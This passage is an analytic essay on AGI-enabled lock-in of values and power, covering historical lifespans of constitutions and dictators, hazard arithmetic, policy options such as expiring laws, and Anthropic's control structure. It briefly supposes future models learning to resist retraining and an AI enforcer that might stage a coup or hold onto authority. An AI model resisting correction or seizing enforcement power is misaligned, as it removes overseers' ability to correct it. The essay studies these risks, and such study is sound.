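The constitution also says that parts of it will probably look wrong in retrospect, and that Anthropic intends to revise it. A revision doesn't change models already trained on the old text, but the company can train the next model on the new one. This is almost the opposite of the AI-enforced constitution described earlier, whose guardian compares each successor with an unchanged original.

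A company that can revise a model's values can remove good ones as well as correct mistaken ones, and a government that took over the company would gain the same power. The constitution also applies only to the models Anthropic trains for general access. It makes a lock-in of values less likely as long as the people in charge want to hear about their mistakes, but it does much less to prevent a lock-in of power.

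In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues on philosophical grounds for continual revision, because a written value becomes dangerous when it stops changing in response to the world it governs. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent before acting, and take consent to mean that the user said yes. Years later, people trust their assistants so much that they agree to almost anything. The assistant still follows the rule exactly, but the rule no longer protects people's freedom to decide for themselves. So preserving a text perfectly might not preserve what its founders cared about.

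### Decades and millions of years

Over the next few decades, the main obstacle to changing AI values will probably be people rather than technology. Developers can already retrain models, and resets can limit some kinds of drift. A company or government that controlled the leading systems could therefore choose to keep their values much the same for a long time or replace them within months. This could change if more capable models learned to resist retraining. Otherwise, changing the values would depend on whether those in control wanted to, or whether others could force them to. There is still little evidence that AI use weakens people's desire for change, but even a weak effect could matter if billions of people consulted a few similar models every day for thirty years.

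The same experiments provide very little evidence about stability over millions of years. They lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks, often with ten or twenty runs of each test. Even if 1,000 month-long runs produced no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.3% a month, which would give a system only about a 3% chance of lasting a century. Failures in present models aren't strong evidence against very long stability either, because an institution built to last would use different systems, and could add votes between copies, frequent resets and inspections that no present developer carries out.

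In the experiments on drift, researchers outside the system knew its intended goal and could compare its behaviour with that goal, as they could in longer tests. But after a million years, the only inspectors might be other AI systems that had learned the goal from their predecessors.

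## How long control lasts: the historical record and the arithmetic

The longest tests of AI systems have lasted weeks, but people have tried for centuries to make laws and governments permanent. How long those laws and governments lasted gives rough figures for the exit hazard, the chance per year that an arrangement ends. None of these people had AGI, so the figures are best read as a baseline that a new regime would have to improve on.

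### Constitutions

Most written constitutions don't last, although the people who write them usually expect them to. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. By the end of that period, governments had replaced 518 and formally suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. A later book by the same researchers, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last longer than nineteen years. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) cites a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of about 900 had lasted a hundred years.

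According to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the yearly chance that a constitution ends rises to about 2.7% at age fifteen, then falls to about 2% by age fifty. These figures don't quite fit the estimate that half of constitutions end within nineteen years, because a yearly risk that never went above 2.7% would leave about 60% in force at that age. A risk of 2% to 4% a year seems a fair summary.

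The fall in risk after age fifteen might mean that constitutions get safer as people grow used to them, or it might mean that weak constitutions end first. Suppose half of all constitutions have a 5% chance of ending each year and half have a 1% chance. The average risk starts at 3%. After fifty years most of the weak ones have ended, and the average among those left is about 1.5%, although no constitution has become safer.

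Elkins and his co-authors think that ambitious presidents and prime ministers are the main threat to constitutions, especially during wars and other crises. They also found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend, which Ginsburg and Melton give as the main reason Norway's has survived for two centuries. This makes it harder to fix a constitution's content forever, since flexibility seems to help constitutions survive. An AI-enforced constitution would have to last without that flexibility or include a way for people to amend it.

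The end of a constitution also needn't change who is in charge. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions after 1844, mostly under authoritarian rule. Conversely, Chile's 1980 constitution, which Pinochet commissioned, outlasted his government, though with large amendments. Only about half of new constitutions come into force within three years of a major shift towards or away from democracy, so these figures are a better measure of how long constitutions last than of how long regimes do.

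### Dictators and their successors

The communist and Nazi regimes didn't keep total control for very long. In extracts from a book chapter that Econlib (2005) published, Bryan Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarian rule or a lucky accident. Given his points about succession and foreign influence, mentioned earlier, a regime that keeps its future leaders from seeing how freer countries work will fall dangerously behind those countries, but if it lets them see, they may lose faith in it before they take over. He therefore considers the two great dangers to be a world government and any technology that solves the problem of succession.

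He considers the deaths of founders especially important. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, he argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, and that prospects are bleak until their whole generation has died.

In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Sandberg estimates that dictators who didn't age would rule only four years longer, which suggests that ageing plays a limited part in ending their rule. Authoritarian rulers stayed in power for about twelve years on average, so this would be an increase of a third. His estimate comes from a database of political leaders, to which he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how far a factor such as age raises or lowers the chance of losing power at any given time.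 A new dictator is in great danger at first. The danger falls as he gets rid of his rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because he is getting old. But few dictators die of natural causes, and most lose power to people close to them.

Caplan guessed that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. If Stalin had faced Sandberg's average risk of losing power for a dictator who didn't age, roughly 6% a year, his chance of lasting the 65 years after 1953 would have been less than 2%. For Caplan to be right, the risk would have to be about a third of a percent a year. A risk that low is conceivable, because Stalin had already survived the dangerous early years and killed most of his potential rivals. Sandberg's average covers many much weaker rulers and is a poor guide to the few who might hold on for centuries.

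The death of a dictator seldom brings down his regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in about nine out of ten of the 79 cases where a dictator died in office after 1946. But the regime often behaves differently afterwards. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's, though the same party stayed in control in each country. Ending death might therefore do more to preserve rulers' values than to preserve their party's power.

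The fall of a regime may not free its subjects. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) that about half of regime changes since the Second World War replaced one autocracy with another. The exit hazard for a particular ruling group is therefore higher than the exit hazard for unfree government, which is the one that matters to people who want to govern themselves.

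The older averages may also be out of date. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders have stayed at about 55. Better medicine or better methods of holding on to power could explain this.

### Harm that outlasts its cause

The damage a regime does can outlast it. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), the economist Nathan Nunn used shipping records and documents on captives' ethnic origins to estimate how many people traders had taken from each African country between 1400 and 1900. Countries that lost more people for their size were poorer in 2000. Nunn found that traders had tended to take more people from the more prosperous areas, which counts against the explanation that they mostly raided places that were already poor. He also estimated the trade's effect on income using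 each country's distance from the places where buyers wanted slaves. Distance affected how many people a country lost but, he argued, had no other strong effect on its income today. The results supported the view that the trade itself had made countries poorer.

The economist Morgan Kelly argues in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many studies of historical persistence are much less certain than they look. Neighbouring places tend to be alike in climate, disease and trade, so fifty African countries provide far less independent evidence than fifty coin tosses. If two random maps each have broad patches of high and low values, the patches will quite often line up. Kelly replaced the historical variable in 27 published studies with random patches like these. In most of the studies, the random patches commonly explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable had.

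Kelly's result means that a strong correlation between an old event and a modern map is weak evidence of persistence unless the researcher has checked for this problem. It doesn't mean that the effects of the slave trades have faded, and there is plenty of other historical evidence of the harm they did. If Nunn is right, the damage lasted for a century after the trade ended and through several changes of government, so counting a loss as over on the day a regime falls would understate it.

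### Facial recognition in China

AI might already be changing the exit hazard. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts, including purchases of facial-recognition AI by the police and other security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture (a large local district) rose by one standard deviation, these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

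Fast-growing cities might have more protests and also buy more technology, without one causing the other. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether a protest happens on a given day, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition three months later. The effect measured this way was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

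They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Because the most restless cities buy the most AI, they didn't simply compare cities. They measured how much unrest followed when the weather favoured it, and found less in places where security agencies had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Security agencies with more AI also went on to hire fewer police, and a larger share of those they hired had desk jobs.

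The purchases also helped pay for better technology. A company that won its first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest was, within two years, producing about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses.

This is good evidence that AI can reduce protest, but weaker evidence that AI makes a regime last longer. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. And if Sandberg is right that dictators mostly lose power to people close to them, street cameras don't obviously help against a disloyal general. The fall in police hiring may matter more, because it means a government needs the loyalty of fewer people.

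### Adding up a loss that might end

Suppose a takeover costs citizens *L* a year, in a form that growth doesn't shrink, such as the loss of self-government. The loss in any future year counts for less because of pure time preference, *δ*, and also because the regime may have ended by then. If the exit hazard is a constant *h*, the weight on a loss *t* years from now is *e*^(−(*δ* + *h*)*t*), and the total over all future years is

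*L* / (*δ* + *h*)

With *δ* at 0.1%, the historical figures and some lower ones give these results:

| Yearly exit hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (average dictator) | 0.02% | practically zero | 12*L* |
| 6.25% (average dictator without ageing) | 0.2% | practically zero | 16*L* |
| 2% (constitution at age fifty) | 14% | practically zero | 48*L* |
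| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | 91*L* |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 500*L* |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1,000*L* |

Abolishing ageing adds only about four years' worth of loss, while cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.1% adds more than 400. These results depend on a low *δ*. If *δ* were 1.5%, a permanent loss would total 67*L* and a loss with a 1% exit hazard would total 40*L*, so it would hardly matter whether a regime could last forever.

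Nobody knows what *h* would be for a regime that relied on AGI, and averaging the possible values would understate the expected loss. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the regime would be as fragile as a dictator who doesn't age, and a 10% chance that it would be permanent. The average hazard is about 5.6%, which gives a total loss of 17*L*. But the expected loss is 90% of 16*L* plus 10% of 1,000*L*, or about 114*L*. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the permanent case, so an estimate based on history could be accurate for nine takeovers in ten and still miss most of the expected loss.

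### Lock-in escape velocity

The hazard may also not be constant. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, rulers who reach lock-in escape velocity get ten secure years, then twenty, then forty. MacAskill doesn't estimate their chance of failing, but if it were 5% in each period, they would have a 36% chance of still being in power after twenty periods, or about 10 million years.

This regime will eventually fall, because it faces a 5% risk of falling in every period, without end. But each period is twice as long as the one before, so the yearly risk halves each time. With *δ* at 0.1%, the expected loss is about 740*L*, compared with about 160*L* if the regime faced the same 5% risk every ten years. For someone deciding whether to prevent the takeover, this regime is not much different from a permanent one.

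If a regime's risk of losing power halves each period, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, it has about a 90% chance of lasting forever. Even a very shaky government, with a 50% risk in the first ten years, 25% in the next twenty, and a risk that keeps halving after that, has about a 29% chance of never losing power.

The record on constitutions suggests that this would be unusual. A regime's yearly risk has to fall quickly as it ages to keep a steady 5% risk over periods that double in length. A constitution whose risk fell at that rate would go from 2.7% a year at age fifteen to about 1.1% at age fifty. The actual figure at fifty is 2%, and part of the fall is probably due to weak constitutions failing first. Dictators become safer after their first few years, but then their risk rises again. So governments have often entrenched themselves, but their yearly risk has not fallen as fast as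 a steady 5% would require.

MacAskill suggests that America's founders may yet influence the very distant future. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived for about 250 years in a form the founders would recognise. If the United States built the first superintelligence and then AGI-enforced institutions based on the same ideas, the founders would have achieved this influence without any technology for doing so. In his example, however, 250 years only reaches the fifth period, and AGI would have to preserve the values through the remaining periods.

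In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons why entrenchment could begin before anyone had decided to make it permanent. Rulers can increase stability gradually, starting before they have all the technology they need. They can first make society stable in other ways, then take centuries to agree on which values to fix. They may also feel they have little choice. If AGI makes technology and politics change many times faster, people might live through several centuries' worth of wars and upheavals in one lifetime, and leaders who only wanted to die peacefully in office would need a far more stable government than any that exists today.

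### A small chance every year

Finnveden and colleagues also give a general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly end up in one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 10% after a century, 63% after a thousand years and 99.995% after ten thousand.

Tyranny locks in a society's future only if it is permanent. If a society enters tyranny at a rate of 0.1% a year and leaves it at 1% a year, it will be a tyranny about 9% of the time in the long run, and it will have another chance to change course each time a tyranny ends.

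Lock-in is also certain to happen eventually only if its yearly chance doesn't fall too fast. If the risk is 10% this century and halves every century after that as people get better at avoiding it, they have about an 81% chance of avoiding it forever. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a society which had made every form of lock-in permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something about itself. That seems right, but it might have stabilised only a lasting ban on permanent rule, which few people would mind.

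The argument doesn't establish when the permanent state will begin or whether it will be good or bad. It also applies to extinction, which is permanent.

### Events that cancel today's effects

If takeovers keep being possible, preventing one may only make room for another. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) has a model that can include this possibility. In the model, an action today slightly raises the chance that the world will soon be in the better of two states, for instance that an intelligent civilisation will exist rather than not. Each year afterwards there is a chance *r* of an "exogenous nullifying event", which puts the world into one of the two states regardless of what anyone did today. For example, a later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that people had saved, or a new civilisation could arise after people had failed to save the first.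 After either event, today's action makes no further difference.

If the action raises the chance of the better state by *p*, and that state is better by *v* each year, the expected benefit is

*p* × *v* / *r*

This has the same form as the sum for a takeover, with *r* in place of *δ* + *h*. But it points to something that sum left out. A takeover's effects can end because the regime collapses, at rate *h*. They can also end, in the sense that matters for a decision, because a similar takeover would have happened later anyway, at some rate *k*. Preventing the first takeover then saves

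*L* / (*δ* + *h* + *k*)

Suppose any takeover would be permanent, *δ* is 0.1%, and preventing one takeover leaves a 1% chance each year of another. Prevention then mostly delays lock-in. It saves 91*L*, instead of the 1,000*L* it would save if no other takeover could follow. So if small yearly chances add up, lock-in looks more likely, but stopping any particular takeover is also less valuable.

The result depends heavily on what else could become permanent. Suppose half of this 1% is the chance of another takeover and half is the chance of setting up lasting protection against takeovers. Preventing the first takeover then saves about 545*L*, because people who avoid it have a nearly even chance of staying free for good.

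Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space. The volume it can reach grows with the cube of time, and if value grows at the same rate, the expected benefit scales with 1/*r*^4. Halving *r* would then multiply the benefit by sixteen instead of two. The result is therefore extremely sensitive to unlikely values of *r*. Someone might be 99% sure that *r* is 1% a year and allow a 1% chance that it is only 0.01%. If yearly value is constant, that 1% chance accounts for about half of the expected benefit. If value grows with the cube of time, it accounts for practically all of it. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks strong for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

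*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also uses a constant hazard, in this case a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that today's trends no longer help us judge a policy's effects. At that rate, the trends have about a 13% chance of still applying in a century. Answers from a forecasting tournament on existential risk imply a lower chance of dramatic change, between 0.05% and 0.7% a year. At 0.2% a year, the trends would have about an 82% chance of lasting the century. Such a change might not end the effects of a takeover, but it would make it harder to predict whether preventing one would turn out well.

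### Published estimates

Several people have estimated how likely lasting control is, but they weren't all answering the same question. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, estimates can't be combined directly if they assume different conditions, cover different periods or concern different outcomes.

Caplan's estimate is the most specific. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this figure involves a lot of guesswork, and it rests mainly on his reading of how totalitarian states rose and fell. Spread evenly, it would be about 0.5% per century, but there is no reason to spread it evenly if the technology that solves succession arrives this century.

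*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more doubtful because the path to such a regime "involves multiple unlikely steps". A regime would have to gain control of a large part of the world and then entrench itself. Needing several steps does lower the estimate, but how much depends on whether the steps are independent. A group that had seized power with a loyal AI army, for example, would already have much of what it needed to keep power. Three independent steps with a 30% chance each have less than a 3% chance of all happening. If taking the first step raised the chance of each of the others to 80%, the figure would be 19%.

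MacAskill's estimate that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century is harder to interpret. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance would fall by a third on average if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settled the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged. It would fall by the same amount if this century were certain to move the probability of a good future from 50% to either 79% or 21%. So someone could accept his figure and still think complete lock-in this century quite unlikely.

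He bases it on a chain of judgements. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100 and 77% by 2045. He thinks that explosive technological progress would more likely than not follow, that one country or alliance would probably then become far more powerful than the rest, and that whoever was in charge would try to stay in power. He supports the last judgement with historical examples. Pope Innocent III, for example, launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

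Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls lock-in this century "reasonably likely", and at least as likely as extinction, mostly because AGI could enforce institutions and defenders could have the advantage in space. It shares many of MacAskill's assumptions about AGI, so its agreement with him adds little evidence. Finnveden and colleagues' figure of at least 20% is for whether trillion-year stability is feasible, so it can't be compared with these estimates of how likely lock-in is.

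None of these numbers could come from the historical exit hazards. If a regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 500 million. Even Caplan's 5% therefore depends on some future government being far more durable than any in the record, and most of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to make a government that durable.

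## Whether to prevent lock-in, postpone it or choose its content

People who agree that AI could make a government last far longer than any in history may still disagree about what to do. Suppose several countries are drafting a treaty on powerful AI. One delegate wants every country to keep its own AI systems and every clause to stay open to amendment, so that nothing becomes permanent. A second wants to ban irreversible decisions for the next few centuries, while people work out what they want. A third wants to outlaw slavery and lifelong rule forever and have AI systems enforce the ban.

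All three delegates would oppose a coup next year, but their plans conflict. If power is widely dispersed, nobody may be strong enough to enforce the second delegate's ban. The third delegate needs an enforcer that nobody can overrule, and the first wants to prevent one from ever existing.

### Dispersing control of AI

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists ways to keep power dispersed, though he warns that many of his ideas may be mistaken. Armies could buy AI from several companies, more than one branch of government could oversee it, and developers could build systems that refuse to help with a coup. Allies of the leading country could also increase their bargaining power. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already have some because they supply essential parts of the chip industry.

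Dispersing power reduces some dangers and increases others. Suppose five groups control powerful AI, and each independently has a 1% chance of attempting something terrible in a given year. If seizing the world takes three of them acting together, the chance that enough of them try is about 0.001%, compared with 1% if a single group had all the power. But if any one of them could release an engineered virus alone, the chance that somebody tries rises from 1% to about 5%. Five developers who fear falling behind one another may also take less care than a single developer would.

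Dispersal is also easy to undo. One developer might pull far ahead of the others, or a government might take them all over. MacAskill estimates that combining different companies' chips would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs, which would tempt a government that wanted to move fast.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, a period he calls the long reflection. Ordinary life would go on, and people could do new things without first settling every question. They would hold back only from steps that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, until they were confident enough about them. Waiting would have option value because humanity could still choose among possible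 futures once it understood them better.

Waiting would lose only a small fraction of the resources we could use. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of what we could ever affect out of reach each year, so a pause of a thousand years would lose about one part in five million. The larger drawback is that the pause might end in extinction or a disastrous permanent settlement. If the chance of that were 0.01% each year, the risk over a thousand years would be almost 10%. Reflection during the pause would have to improve the future by more than that to be worthwhile, unless people would face the same danger without pausing.

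A more basic objection is that a long pause needs an enforcer. One group that sent ships to other stars, or gave its children unshakeable beliefs, could settle part of the question while everybody else was still discussing it. Somebody would have to watch for such things for centuries and be able to stop them. Hanson raised this worry about MacAskill's similar proposal. The enforcer might stage a coup. It would also have to decide which actions counted as irreversible, and it would have a reason to find that people weren't ready, because it would lose its job when the reflection ended. Even if it behaved perfectly, the people who made the final decision would have grown up under its rules and might not think to question them.

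A pause of a few years in AI development would need less enforcement, but it creates a similar problem. MacAskill suggests that a country with a big lead could slow down at the crucial time without losing its lead. China might accept an American lead in return for a verifiable promise to share power and benefits. He argues that the United States should be glad to make such a promise, because 80% of an enormous gain is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. But he warns that plans with a single leader could produce one extremely powerful body. He prefers versions in which several companies share power within the leading country, several democracies lead together, or the whole world takes part.

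Preventers could more easily accept another of his suggestions, that the United States and China each limit how many chips or power stations they build in a year. Neither country would need authority over the other. If one broke its limit, the other would probably notice and could start building too. Such limits would work less well for software improvements, which are much harder to see from outside.

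### Making some things permanent

Choosers point out that if people can revise everything, they can abolish their freedom to revise. Because small yearly chances of permanent tyranny add up, a society that makes no protection permanent will probably fall into such a tyranny eventually. A lasting ban on permanent rule might remove most of that danger while restricting later people very little. This is a good argument for some permanence, provided the ban works and its enforcer doesn't become the tyrant.

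Countries have tried to write unchangeable rules. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Honduras's 1982 constitution barred amendments to its ban on re-electing presidents, but the Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. The ban lasted only as long as judges were willing to apply it. An AI enforcer might be much harder to replace with a more compliant one, which would help protect good rules but also make bad rules harder to escape.

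Basic rights are harder to lock in than a ban on tyranny, because somebody has to decide who has them. A permanent list of rights from 1750 might have left out enslaved people. If most future beings are digital, as MacAskill expects, a permanent law that made them property would let people own most of the future population. If the law instead gave each of them a vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and decide everything. He says he doesn't know what a good arrangement would be, and he thinks any early decisions on some matters, including AI rights, should be temporary.

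Someone who wants to choose what gets locked in could fix a method of reasoning instead of its conclusions. MacAskill argues that an AI system with a slightly mistaken way of thinking about ethics might correct itself, whereas one with slightly mistaken moral views would be more likely to preserve them. He doubts that companies will build systems that reason about ethics for themselves, since companies want predictable and uncontroversial answers. Such a system might also be harder to control, because it would rely on its own moral reasoning and so have less reason to let people correct it.

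### A safer world that is 5% worse

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case called Strong World Government, in which small terrorist groups have gained weapons that could kill everyone. If the world's governments unite under a strong central one, the chance that such weapons cause extinction this century falls from 1% to zero. But the new government permanently reduces cultural and moral diversity and tightens control over citizens, which makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

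Let extinction be worth 0, and let survival without the world government be worth 1. Staying as we are then has an expected value of 0.99, and the world government has a value of 0.95. To explain the difference, the paper splits the effect of any action into two parts:

(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

*P* is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid one. *x* marks the action, here forming the government, and *b* marks what happens otherwise. The first part, the action's existential impact, is 0.01 × 1, a gain of 0.01. The second part, its trajectory impact, is 1 × (0.95 − 1), a loss of 0.05. The net effect of forming the government is a loss of 0.04.

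The paper uses this example against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts any drastic and permanent loss of potential as an existential catastrophe, but 5% isn't drastic, so only the first part of the example matters under Maxipok, which therefore recommends the government. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, most useful if nearly all likely futures are either very good or very bad. A defender could add that real world governments would seldom do such moderate damage. If this one had a 10% chance of becoming a total and permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe, Maxipok would reject it too.

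Forethought chose the numbers for illustration, and fairly modest changes to them reverse the result. The government would be worth having if it removed more than five percentage points of risk. A 1% risk that recurred every century would add up to more than 5% by the end of the sixth century, so a government that removed it would be worth having, assuming nothing else reduced the risk and most of the future's value came after that.

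The result also depends on the loss being permanent. If later people had a chance *q* of undoing the damage early on, the expected loss would be 5% × (1 − *q*). The government would be the better choice once *q* was above 80%, so someone who doubts that lock-in would last would favour it.

A chooser might also object that the comparison overvalues staying as we are. Suppose that without the world government there is a 10% chance of some worse lock-in that halves the future's value, and that the government would prevent it. Staying as we are is then worth 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, slightly less than the government's 0.95.

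People who care mainly about those alive now may also disagree with Forethought's conclusion, since a 1% chance of killing more than eight billion people means over 80 million expected deaths. But they would have reason to look for a third option first. If the countries could halve the risk by inspecting laboratories together, with no lasting effect on anyone's freedom, the expected value would be 0.995, higher than that of either choice in the example.

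### Laws that expire

MacAskill suggests that important new laws and institutions should lapse after a set time, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who had agreed to a law would be dead by then. Advanced AI could undermine this reasoning by greatly extending lives, or by making so much happen in 19 years that the limit came too late. For the second problem, MacAskill suggests setting the limit by the amount of computation done instead of by years.

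An expiry date can also make an agreement easier to reach. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and the new terms came into force four years later. Forethought reports that starting with temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

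The main drawback of expiry dates is uncertainty. Madison replied to Jefferson that people might lose respect for a government they revised so often, and that a government might expire before they had agreed on the next. A treaty on AI that lapsed during a crisis could leave rivals free to race when they trusted each other least. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping the old terms in force for a year or two while they negotiated.

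Expiry clauses fail if the people who decide whether to renew the law can't or won't refuse. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the US government 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The German law of 1933 that let Hitler's cabinet legislate without parliament also had a four-year limit. By 1937 Hitler had banned all parties except his own, and parliament renewed the law.

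If a law must be renewed every 20 years and voters have a 10% chance of rejecting it each time, it has about a 0.5% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the chance of rejection is only 0.1%, the law has a 95% chance of lasting that long. An expiry clause is therefore most useful when the voters don't depend on those who benefit from the law. If an AI system enforces the law, the system's designers would also need to make it give up its authority when the law expires.

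### Temporary limits on claims in space

Early claims to space might last because settlers could defend them, so delaying settlement would keep open the question of who gets nearly all the resources people could ever use. MacAskill's proposals range from outright bans to informal norms. A limit could wait until the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty might require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow it only for science.

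Countries would give up almost nothing today by agreeing to such a clause, because hardly anyone in government expects rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years. MacAskill thinks a negotiator might be able to add one without much opposition. Countries would give up far more later, when the clause kept them from using most of the Sun's energy.

That is also when a country would be most tempted to leave. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets any member withdraw on a year's notice, and a country with self-replicating mining robots might need only a few years to gain a permanent lead. A limit would be more secure if other countries could see launches and respond before the leader had grown too strong. At present the likely rule is that whoever takes something keeps it, so agreeing on a limit early would at least give other countries a better rule to defend.

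### Who controls Anthropic

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's rules are a small real-world example of people trying to settle who will control powerful AI.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company in which the holders of two special shares have most of the power but no right to profits from those shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company, uses its share to elect and remove a majority of the board. A holding company owned by seven co-founders has the other share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't outvote it, even if they all agree. Employees' shares let them vote on only a few matters.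 The directors must balance investors' returns against the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but they don't lose their vote by doing so. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that their special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree how to vote, the share follows the split among ordinary shareholders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once that share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

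The trust's share has no expiry date. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company shortly before it went public, says that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. At that time, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and a large majority of several classes of shareholders. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that under the new arrangement the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The trust is therefore a weaker check on the founders than its control of the board suggests, because it only works if employees don't side with them.

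Employees can have a lot of power even without a formal vote. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against investors, but a board that tried to stop a popular project could still face a similar revolt by employees.

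The case for founder control is that it lets the company give up profit for safety. Founders could delay a dangerous model without shareholders replacing them, and nobody could buy the company against their wishes. If founder control ended, their power would go mainly to investors, who have less reason to accept such a delay, and not to the public. Seven people who share control with a trust are also safer than one person with all of it.

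But the public didn't choose the seven founders and can't remove them. The founders could be sincerely wrong about what is good for humanity, or change their minds about it, and ordinary shareholders couldn't correct them. The trust can't simply step in either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it has no authority over daily management or strategy, and Mowshowitz adds that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Founder control appeals most to people who already trust these founders, but the reason to limit power is that such trust can be mistaken.

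The arrangement is less worrying than a permanent one because it has an end. If each founder independently had a 3% chance of leaving each year, their control would have about an 84% chance of lasting twenty years and a 34% chance of lasting forty. But the founders' share expires only when people leave, and AI might let people live and work much longer. A fixed date would avoid this problem. For example, the share could lapse after fifteen years unless the trust and a majority of ordinary shareholders both voted to keep it. The founders would then have time to resist pressure for quick profits, but they would need other people's agreement to stay in control.

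Even a good expiry clause would protect outsiders only while courts could enforce it. If a company's AI became powerful enough for its leaders to ignore the courts, they would follow the company's rules only as far as they wished. The more important checks on any AI company are therefore a government that can overrule it and other developers whose systems are nearly as capable.
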